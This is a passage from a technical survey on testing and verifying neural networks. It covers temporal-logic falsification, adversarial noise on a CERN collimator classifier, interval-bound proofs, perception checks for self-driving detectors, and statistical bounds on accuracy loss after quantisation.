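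Accuracy scores change in steps whose size depends on the clause. Over 10,000 images, one extra error changes the average drop by only 0.01 points, so a search guided by the average clause has an almost smooth surface to follow. With batches of 16, each image is worth 6.25 points, so a search guided by the worst batch would face long flat stretches, like those in the gear requirements on which the language model failed. A decision tree can match such a surface because its predictions also change in steps, whereas a standard Gaussian process assumes a smooth surface. Cross-entropy needs only a ranking of the samples, but a ranking with many ties gives it little information about which samples are better.

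An optimiser's speed matters less when each test takes a long time. TOGGLE's searches took about 27 minutes per configuration. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per round on the car problems, which would add only about 5% to a 27-minute test. For a small image classifier that can be tested in a few seconds, the same delay would take up most of the search time, and a faster algorithm could try many more configurations.

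A language model might also encode useful facts about networks, such as that the first and last layers often tolerate less compression than the middle ones. It could use these facts only if the prompt described the layers, just as the car results depended on the words "throttle" and "brake". Even a few good proposals could give another algorithm a better starting point than a random configuration.

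A designer can usually estimate a configuration's energy use from its settings without running the network, so any search algorithm can skip candidates that would save less energy than the best passing configuration so far. Bayesian optimisation could gain the most, because its model would have to predict only accuracy. In the toy problem, the combined cost jumps from −15 at (20, 40) to above 0 just past the accuracy limit, and a smooth model fits such a jump badly. The accuracy drop is much easier to model because it rises steadily across the limit, from 1 point at (20, 40) to 1.25 at (25, 50).

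## Searching over inputs instead of network settings

The searches for networks that use fewer resources change the network and keep the test data fixed. The same formulas and scores also work for searching over inputs to a fixed network, which is the original form of falsification.

For an image classifier, a configuration search might find that 6-bit weights keep accuracy on every batch within 15 points on 10,000 stored pictures. An input search would look for slightly altered pictures that the 6-bit network misclassifies, and finding even one would be useful.

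### A classifier at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, uses bent crystals to steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. A crystal works only within a small range of angles, so operators rotate it while two monitors record radiation. At the right angle, radiation usually falls near the crystal and peaks at the absorber. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural network that helps operators spot this effect, called channeling.

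The network classifies a sliding window of the most recent stretch of both recordings. Each new reading moves the window forward one step. For every window, the network returns three scores that add to 1: one for channeling, one for no channeling, and one for a weaker effect that operators want to avoid. The trace of these scores replaces the accuracy signal. If the network reports channeling at the wrong angle, operators may stop the scan too early. If it misses the right angle, they have to repeat the scan.

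RWTH Aachen University's *Paper at RExAI 2026* (2026) announces a follow-up by Fink, Fernandez Adiego and Katoen, *Verifying STL Properties of Sliding-Window Neural Classifiers under Adversarial Perturbations*. The follow-up considers how to verify, using signal temporal logic, that sliding-window classifiers withstand harmful changes to their input. In crystal alignment, an operator might require the network to report channeling confidently for several windows in a row at some point in the scan. For a scan of eight windows, with p as the channeling score, such a requirement could be:

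eventually{0–5} always{0–2} (p ≥ 0.7)

At least three consecutive windows must then score 0.7 or more. Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.1. The best run of three is windows 4 to 6, whose lowest score is 0.8, so the robustness value is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Noise that pushes any one of those three windows below 0.7, without raising any other window, breaks the requirement. It would have to push all three below 0.7 to break the weaker requirement, eventually (p ≥ 0.7).

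### One noise signal for all the windows

Fink and colleagues allow two kinds of noise. Both monitors respond to the same beam, so a shared component can shift each reading by up to 10% of that monitor's standard deviation. Electronic noise can shift each monitor's readings separately by up to another 2%. The limits come from noise in normal recordings.

A gradient search starts with a noise signal and computes how the score would respond to a small change in each noise value. It moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, resets any value beyond the limits to the nearest limit, and repeats. Sixteen consecutive windows of 630 readings cover 645 time steps, and with three noise values per step the search has 1,935 unknowns. Nelder–Mead would need 1,936 tests before its first move, whereas one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the score for every unknown.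 The standard robustness value depends on only one window at a time, so a smooth score may guide this search better.

Fink and colleagues require the noise to be the same signal in every window, so that consecutive windows have the same value for every reading they share. A reading in the middle of the stretch appears in all 16 windows. A search that perturbed each window separately could give that reading 16 different values, which no monitor could have recorded.

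They tried this on one recorded scan, using a single noise signal to lower the channeling score in windows 190 to 205. The predictions changed from channeling to the weaker effect throughout those windows, and the rest of the trace looked unchanged. If those windows were the scan's only sustained detection, the noise would also violate the "eventually" requirement. They searched for noise that would make as many windows as possible wrong, but fewer errors can be enough to violate a formula, as with the single wrong window in the eight-window example.

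An attack can also create an impossible input by changing readings after preprocessing. Before classification, the software rescales each window to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an attack changes only one rescaled reading, the mean is no longer 0, so no real recording could have produced that input. Fink and colleagues avoid this by adding the noise to the original readings and including the rescaling in the gradient calculation.

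In their tests on 296 single windows, a naive attack on the rescaled data appeared to leave the prediction unchanged on only 9.5%. After they checked each altered window against the real pipeline and the noise limits, the figure was 76.7%. With the search designed for the real pipeline, it was 79.4%.

Only 66.9% of windows withstood another naive attack, which repaired its inputs after changing them. If the check enforced the noise limits as described, that attack found valid failures on about 37 more windows than the specialised attack did. Either the specialised attack misses many failures, or the check accepted noise that it should have rejected. Results also varied with the software, as 79.4% of windows withstood the specialised attack in one toolbox and 83.8% in another. The true resistance to noise could be lower than any of these figures.

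Fink and colleagues also retrained the network on noisy examples that the attack had generated. The share of windows that withstood the specialised attack rose from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% with twice as much noise. Accuracy without noise rose from 93.9% to 94.3%.

### Proving that no noise breaks the requirement

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification can find errors but doesn't guarantee their absence. A proof has to cover all the allowed noise at once. Fink and colleagues mention interval propagation as one way to do this for a single input, and it could extend to a temporal requirement. A program would compute bounds on the network's scores for each window, check the formula on those bounds, and refine the bounds if the result is inconclusive.

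Bounds on the inputs can be carried through a network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, and noise can put x anywhere from 1 to 1.2 and y from 0.5 to 0.7. The result must lie between 2 × 1 − 0.7 = 1.3 and 2 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.9. Repeating this through every layer gives the lowest and highest possible scores for each window.

The formula's minimums and maximums then turn these ranges into a range for the robustness value. If the whole range is above 0, no allowed noise can break the requirement. If it is entirely below 0, all allowed noise breaks it. A range that includes 0 is inconclusive.

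An invented example with two windows shows why refinement helps. Let u be one noise value between −1 and 1 that affects both windows. The first window's channeling score is 0.6 + 0.2u, the second's is 0.6 − 0.2u, and the requirement is eventually (p ≥ 0.5).

| Noise range | First window's score | Second window's score | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
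| −1 to 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Over the full range, the bounds allow both scores to be 0.4 at once, although that would require u to be both −1 and 1. Splitting the range in half removes this impossible case and proves the requirement.

Bounding each window separately therefore allows the inconsistent noise that the gradient search had to exclude. A proof is still valid, because a requirement that holds for a set of noise that includes impossible cases also holds for the possible ones. But a violation found this way might depend on noise that cannot occur.

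Such a proof could be hard to carry out for a real scan. Halving the range of each of 1,935 noise values once would create more than 10^582 cases, so the program would have to choose its splits carefully. The rescaling also makes the proof harder, because the mean and standard deviation depend on the noise. Fink and colleagues note that verification tools typically need special approximations for the square root and division in this step.

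### Following objects through a video

The output of a self-driving car's object detector isn't an ordinary signal, because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), first published in 2018, adds "for every object" and "for some object" to the usual operators. A formula can also store a frame's number to compare an object in that frame with objects in later ones. In an example from *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2020), whenever the detector classifies an object as a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it must keep classifying that object as a cyclist with probability above 0.6 for the next five frames.

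In one test, the detector SqueezeDet processed a recorded drive behind a cyclist from the public KITTI collection. The requirement failed because, in frames 84 and 85, the detector found no cyclist and instead labelled a pedestrian at the same position. If the car's software can tolerate such a brief mix-up, a looser formula can also accept a pedestrian detected with probability above 0.6 within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. The recording satisfies this version, according to the granted patent *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023).

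The looser formula could hide a real failure, since a pedestrian standing near a missed cyclist would satisfy it. The original formula can also raise a false alarm when a cyclist rides out of view, because an object missing from a frame doesn't count as a cyclist.

The scores also need careful interpretation, because the size of a violation reflects how confident the detector was before it lost the cyclist. A wrong class scores minus infinity, but the if-then rule takes the larger of that and the score of the negated "if" part. If the detector identifies a cyclist with probability 0.9 and then loses it, that frame scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. At a probability of 0.75, it would score −0.05. An optimiser could therefore raise the score by making the detector less confident, and below 0.7 the requirement would no longer apply.

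*Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* points out that this requirement needs no correct labels, because it compares the detector's output only with its earlier output. A detector that labeled every cyclist a pedestrian would pass. But for the experiment, Fainekos and colleagues had to match the objects across frames by hand.

In 2019, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues used the logic to compare SqueezeDet with another detector, YOLO, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*. The errors they found included missed and misclassified objects, such as a cyclist seen from behind, according to USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school. *Formalizing and evaluating requirements of perception systems* describes a later language that adds operators for reasoning about space.

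All of this checks recorded video and involves no search. But the 2020 patent application's software also runs inside Sim-ATAV, a simulation framework for testing self-driving cars, where a program could vary the scene and use the TQTL score to look for violations.

### Watching a controller's neurons

Some networks control a machine directly. In *FalsifAI*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested 18 such networks, which ran a car's cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a power converter. Ordinary falsification looks only at how the machine behaves, so it can keep searching around one low score and miss failures elsewhere. *FalsifAI* adds a second guide, neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network's internal behaviour the tests have triggered.

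A controller runs many times during one drive, so their eight coverage measures take time into account. *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) explains one that counts a neuron as covered if its output rises by more than a set amount within a set interval. If the amount is 0.5 and the interval is three steps, outputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 would cover the neuron. An outer loop generates input signals that cover more neurons, and an inner loop searches near those signals for lower robustness values.

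On six cruise-control problems, with 30 attempts each, FalsifAI found violations significantly more often than the standard tools Breach and S-TaLiRo. It did not always beat a version whose outer loop spread tests over the range of inputs without considering neurons. That version is a better control than the standard tools for judging neuron coverage, and the result suggests that much of the gain on cruise control came from spreading the tests out. Across their wider set of experiments, though, Zhang and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage guided the search better than input coverage.

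Other researchers have questioned whether neuron coverage helps to find errors in networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) examined this dispute. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 89 papers, still lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. This doubt matters less for FalsifAI than for a method that treats coverage as evidence of quality, because FalsifAI uses coverage only to choose tests and uses the formula to determine whether a run fails.

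Simulation can be slow, so *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) uses simpler, faster programs as substitutes during the search. The method's success rate was 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, another falsification toolbox.

### What each method needs

The table compares these methods with the configuration searches.

| Method | Correct labels | Access to the network | Simulator | Meaning of a violation |
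|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration search | for every test image | outputs | for hardware not yet built | these settings lose too much accuracy on the test data |
| CERN gradient search | whether the scan contains channeling | gradients | no | one allowed noise signal hides the channeling |
| Interval proof | whether the scan contains channeling | all weights | no | all allowed noise breaks the requirement |
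| TQTL on recorded video | none for the cyclist rule, but matched objects | outputs | no | the detections are inconsistent over time |
| FalsifAI | none | neuron outputs | yes | the simulated machine breaks its requirement |

A violation's practical importance also depends on how likely it is. The CERN search looks for the most harmful noise within the limits, but real noise is partly random and may almost never take that form. If the simulator is accurate, a FalsifAI violation is closer to an accident than a wrong label is, because it involves the whole machine.

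An engineer could combine the two kinds of search by running an input search on the network that a configuration search has selected. Rounding makes a quantised network's output change in steps, with a slope of zero between them, so the engineer could compute the gradients on the unrounded network and then test each noisy input on the quantised one. Running the same search on the 8-bit baseline would show whether the resource-saving settings had made the network more vulnerable to noisy inputs.

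## What a finished search shows about future accuracy

A finished search leaves the designer with one configuration and the accuracy signal it produced on a particular set of labelled pictures. The designer needs separate evidence for each further conclusion, whether it is about configurations the search never tried, new batches of similar pictures, or pictures taken in different conditions.

### Untested configurations

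If a designer ships one fixed configuration, failures in the others hardly matter. But if the device can change its settings while it runs, every permitted configuration has to meet the requirement.

Suppose that 1% of the permitted configurations violate the specification. A configuration drawn uniformly at random passes with probability 0.99, so 100 independent draws all pass with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. It takes 299 draws without a violation to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of configurations fail.

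This calculation doesn't apply to a guided search, because each test depends on the earlier ones. If annealing runs its last 60 tests near one passing configuration, those tests provide almost no information about distant configurations. The number of tests alone therefore isn't enough to calculate the probability that the search missed a violation.

Whether a search finds a violation also depends on how the formula is written. In an experiment in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024), the optimiser CMA-ES ran from 50 random starting points, with 2,500 simulations each, and found a known violation from 12 of them. With an extra clause in the formula, it found the violation from none of them, although the same input still violated the requirement.

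Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and builds on those that reach new parts of the code. The chance of finding a particular error rises during a fuzzing campaign, which Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Estimators designed for unguided testing then substantially understate the remaining risk, and an engineer who relies on them may stop orders of magnitude too early. According to Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a campaign can reach.

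*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents a falsification search that also estimates the violations its tests have missed. The search divides the space of settings into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the tests in each. It classifies a box as passing if even the pessimistic predictions are above zero, and as violating if even the optimistic ones are below zero. It splits the undecided boxes and tests them further, then estimates what share of the whole space violates the requirement.

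The main test was a simulated F-16 that has to avoid hitting the ground, with three starting angles as inputs. From 2,338 feet, Part-X found a violation in 35 of 50 runs of 5,000 simulations each. Random sampling found one in 15 of 50 runs, apparently with 250,000 simulations per run. From 2,338.5 feet neither method found a violation, and Part-X put the violating share between 0 and about 9 in a million. That is more useful than "no violation found", although it doesn't settle whether one exists. (The paper's conclusion describes this share as the probability that a violation exists, which is a different quantity. From 2,300 feet the share was only 0.07%, yet violations certainly existed.)

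The guarantees assume that the robustness value is smooth within each of a collection of regions and that the parameters of the Gaussian processes are known. The method also has to cover the space with boxes. That is feasible for three angles, but halving the range of each of 40 mode shares just once produces about a trillion boxes. Some of Part-X's estimates for ARCH-COMP were also clearly wrong.

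Importance sampling is another option, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines with adaptive exploration. The program draws more tests from regions where violations seem likely, then weights the results to correct for this. If a region makes up 1% of the space but receives 20% of the draws, each violation there counts as 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 of a violation. Calculating the weights requires the probability of every draw, which an ordinary annealing search doesn't provide.

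### How bad a batch can get by chance

The main question about the configuration the designer ships is how accurate it will be on new batches. Suppose each image independently has a 6% chance of being newly wrong and a 5% chance of being newly right. In a batch of 100, accuracy drops by 1 percentage point on average. The variance per image is 0.06 + 0.05 − 0.01², or about 0.11, so the standard deviation for the batch is √(100 × 0.11), or about 3.3 points. Among 100 such batches, the worst will typically lose 9 or 10 points by chance alone.

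The table varies the share of images that change between right and wrong, while keeping the average drop at 1 point.

| Images that change | Standard deviation per batch (points) | Typical worst of 100 batches (points) | Share of losing batches that lose over 5 points | Chance that some batch loses 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 6 or 7 | 4% | almost none |
| 11% | 3.3 | 9 or 10 | 16% | 1 in 800 |
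| 14% | 3.7 | 10 or 11 | 21% | under 1% |
| 29% | 5.4 | 14 or 15 | 38% | 30% |

In the ResNet44 measurements that motivated Spantidi and colleagues, the worst batch lost 10 points, and more than a fifth of the losing batches lost over 5. Both figures are much like those in the 14% row, and chance is enough to explain them.

The 16-point batch from ResNet56 is harder to dismiss as chance. A change rate of 29% would make such a batch unsurprising, but about 38% of the losing batches would then lose more than 5 points, and no more than a fifth did. At a change rate of 14%, fewer than 1% of 100-batch sets would contain a 16-point batch. But the group had 21 combinations of network and small-image dataset to choose its examples from. If all 21 had that change rate, the chance of at least one such batch would be about 14%. A cluster of similar images in batch 47 is another possible explanation.

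They could have checked this without running the network again, by shuffling the stored result for each image into, say, 1,000 new sets of batches and counting how often the worst batch in a set is at least as bad as the original worst batch. If that happens often, the designer has learned nothing specific about the original worst batch.

An "always" requirement also becomes stricter as the recording gets longer. At a change rate of 11%, the network would break a limit of 10 points by chance in about 22% of new sets of 100 batches. It would break a limit of 15 points in only about one set in 800, but over 10,000 batches the probability rises to about 12%. A limit that suits a test of 100 batches may therefore be far too tight for a year of use.

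### How many answers really change

The 2022 paper doesn't report how many images changed between right and wrong, but researchers have measured this for compressed language models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call such changes flips. They tested six ways of quantising a model on seven sets of questions. Accuracy moved by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. (They don't count a change from one wrong answer to another.)

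Almost as many answers improve as get worse, even though there are more ways to be wrong, because the model's wrong answers change more easily. A small disturbance changes an answer only if the model's probabilities for its first and second choices are close. The gap between them, called the margin, tends to be smaller on questions the model gets wrong. For a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One form of 4-bit quantisation changed 3.7% of this model's right answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones. With four options, at least a third of the changed wrong answers typically become right.

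Harder tests had more flips. Another 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of the answers on MMLU but 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

In the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the median flip rate was 12%, close to the 11% in the example above. The rate was 13.7% for older community-made models and 4.8% for newer releases from one vendor. In both groups, the flip rate was a little over five times the median change in accuracy, so newer methods flip fewer answers, but the change in average accuracy still understates the flips by about the same factor. Some flips may have nothing to do with compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a compressed decision model, measures how many decisions change for other reasons, following earlier work that subtracted the flips caused by restarts and changes of software or batch.

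Readers can calculate the flip rate if a paper reports one number besides the two accuracies. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes correctness agreement, the share of items that both models get right. If the baseline scores 70%, the compressed network scores 69%, and both get the same 64% of items right, then the compressed network gets 6% of the items newly wrong and 5% newly right.

Changes in a model's choices can also be estimated without correct labels. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original gives three words probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the copy gives them 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the total variation is 0.05. The share of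 positions where the most likely next word (or piece of a word) changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. An average of 0.05 therefore means about 5% of choices change, but it doesn't show how many of the new choices are wrong. The ratio was lower on computer code for two models tested later.

### Choosing the best of many configurations

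A search adds its own bias because it compares configurations on one set of images and picks the one with the best result. That result is partly due to luck on those particular images, which won't carry over to new ones.

The 2022 searches used a quarter of each dataset, which for CIFAR-100's test set would be 2,500 images. With a flip rate of 11%, the standard error of the average drop is 100 × √(0.11/2,500), or 0.66 points. This is larger than the strictest average limit of 0.5 points.

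A configuration whose true average accuracy loss is 2 points has about a 7% chance of passing a 1-point limit when measured on 2,500 images. If the search tries ten such configurations and their measurement errors are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes. In practice the chance is lower, because every configuration runs on the same images and so the errors are related. But configurations that lose more accuracy usually save more energy, so a search for the largest saving will tend to pick those that passed by chance.

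The worst batch also looks better during the search, because the worst of 25 batches typically loses 7 or 8 points, compared with 9 or 10 for the worst of 100. Testing the winner on the full test set only partly fixes this, because a quarter of those images were used to select it. If its true drop is 2 points and it measured 1 point on that quarter, the expected drop on the full set is 1.75 points.

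Comparisons between methods with similar scores are particularly unreliable. Singh compared two 4-bit compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, that each use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Changing that sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. In one of these comparisons, the methods differed by only 0.58 points over 1,000 maths problems, although 17.7% of the answers flipped between methods.

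Singh's sample-size formula shows how much data a designer needs to confirm that the average drop is within a limit:

images needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / gap²

The gap is the difference between the true drop and the limit, written as a fraction. The constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance that an acceptable network passes. With a flip rate of 11% and a gap of 1 percentage point, the designer needs about 6,800 images. Halving the gap quadruples this to 27,200, which is more than the CIFAR-100 test set contains.

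Singh applies the formula to claims that accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction. The formula is too optimistic for these claims because a network has to pass two tests, one for each direction. When the true difference is zero, the chance of passing both is 60%, not 80%. The formula is right for a designer who only needs to rule out a loss of accuracy, since that requires only one test.

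### Held-out batches

The simplest fix for selection bias is to set some batches aside, finish the search without them, and then test the chosen configuration on them once. If that configuration fails and the designer looks for another, those batches have become part of the search.

A designer with several finalists can test them all if the confidence level accounts for the number of finalists tested. *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (2026) uses confidence regions that hold for many candidates at once. With ten finalists, a basic version is to require 99.5% confidence for each, which keeps the chance of any false assurance to at most 5%.

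Held-out batches also give a failure rate, but as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out, an estimated rate needs a bound on its uncertainty. If n independent batches all pass, the upper limit p on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 100 batches, p is about 3%. The exact binomial bound extends this to batches that fail:

| Failures in 100 held-out batches | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
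|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 10.2% |
| 13 | just under 20% |

The last row applies to the soft limit. To be 95% confident that at least 80% of future batches will lose no more than 5 points, the designer can accept at most 13 batches over that limit, although the formula allows 20. With ten finalists at 99.5% confidence each, the 3% in the first row rises to 5.2%.

The bound requires independent batches drawn from the same source as the future ones. Reshuffling 10,000 images into new batches adds no evidence. A hundred consecutive batches from one drive aren't independent, so counting drives instead of batches would be safer.

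The tester also has to fix the number of tests in advance. A tester who recalculates the bound after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good has many chances to be misled by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) solves this problem for a related quantity, the probability that the next test reveals a failure unlike any seen so far. Its upper bound holds at every step simultaneously, so the tester can stop whenever the bound falls below the chosen threshold.

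### Bounds on the size of the loss

Unlike a failure rate, conformal prediction gives a limit on how much a batch might lose, using only the ranking of past results. Suppose 99 held-out batches and the next batch are independent draws from the same source. The next batch is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so there is at least a 95% probability that it loses no more than the fifth-worst held-out batch. If that held-out batch lost 7 points, the limit is 7 points.

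*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a system that is still running. A program observes the first part of a signal, predicts the rest and computes a robustness value from the prediction. For each of k earlier recordings, it subtracts the true robustness value from the predicted one. It sorts these differences from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the allowed error rate. If the predicted value for the running system is 4 and the selected difference is 1.5, the true value is at least 2.5 with probability 1 − δ.

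The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the predictor can be any neural network. But the recordings must be independent, and each must cover the whole requirement. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 recordings, or 190,000 labelled images if the requirement covers 100 batches of 100 images.

The 95% is also an average over all situations. Suppose a tenth of the recordings come from night drives. A limit that holds for 99% of day drives but only 60% of night drives still holds for 95% of drives overall.

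Tail risk, discussed earlier for hardware that behaves randomly, has two standard measures. The value-at-risk at 95% is the loss that only 5% of batches exceed, and the conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in those worst 5%. Two networks that each lose more than 7 points on 5% of batches can have the same value-at-risk, even if one loses 8 points on each of those batches and the other loses 40. Their conditional values-at-risk would be 8 and 40 points.

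*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* shows how to estimate such measures of the robustness value from recordings, with a stated confidence. The paper uses these estimates to choose the least risky of four neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. A small sample limits the precision, because with 100 batches the conditional value-at-risk is an average of only five numbers.

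### Groups that will come up again

Even a very precise bound on arbitrary batches may not be what a designer needs, which is accuracy on the kinds of pictures that will keep occurring in use, such as pictures of cyclists. A loss that affects only one kind of picture can be almost invisible in a mixed batch. If a class makes up 1% of the data and loses 40 points of accuracy, a batch of 100 contains one such picture on average, and the class adds only 0.4 points to the batch's expected drop.

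Several studies have found losses concentrated in particular groups. Hooker and colleagues found them in individual ImageNet classes. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) found that 4-bit quantisation mostly preserved the correctness of model-written code, and that the statistically significant changes were concentrated in the more complex Python tasks. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the effects of quantisation on reasoning varied with the language, model and method.

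The repair is simple for CIFAR-100. The test set contains exactly 100 images of each of its 100 classes, so sorting the file by class produces 100 batches of 100, one per class. The formulas, scores and search then work unchanged, and always (d ≤ 15) now limits the loss in every class.

Chance still affects the results. With a flip rate of 11%, the worst of 100 classes will typically lose 9 or 10 points even if compression harms all classes equally. A class has to lose at least 13 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. But unlike an arbitrary batch, a class can be tested again on new pictures. If new pictures of bicycles show the same loss, the loss is real and a designer can expect it to continue.

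The designer should choose the groups before seeing the results, since anyone who tries enough ways of dividing the data will find a bad group by luck. Rare groups also need extra pictures, because the failure rate could still be 14% even if 20 night drives produce no failures.

### When conditions change

The bounds above all assume that future data resemble the test data. If only the mix of pictures changes, the designer can correct for it by reweighting the results for each kind of picture. Suppose the drop is 0.5 points on easy pictures, which make up 90% of the test set, and 5.5 points on hard ones, which make up the other 10%. The average drop is 0.45 + 0.55 = 1 point. If hard pictures make up 40% of the data in use, the average rises to 0.3 + 2.2 = 2.5 points, even though the drop on each kind is unchanged. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this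 kind of reweighting, based on how often each class of situation is expected to occur in operation.

Reweighting requires test data for every situation and stable results within each one. If the test set contains no snow, reweighting can't estimate the network's accuracy in snow. Even in a situation the test set covers, a dirty lens might reduce the network's margins and make more answers flip. Answers flip both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so the net loss in accuracy could rise a lot or hardly at all.

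A large robustness value would give some protection, but a search that pushes towards the boundary rarely ends with one because it reduces the safety margin to save energy.

After release, a device could occasionally run the baseline and the altered network on the same new pictures and count how often their labels differ. These occasional checks use little energy and don't require correct labels. If the labels differed on 12% of the test pictures but differ on 25% of the new ones, the old accuracy figures probably no longer apply, and the designer should label some of the new pictures and test again.
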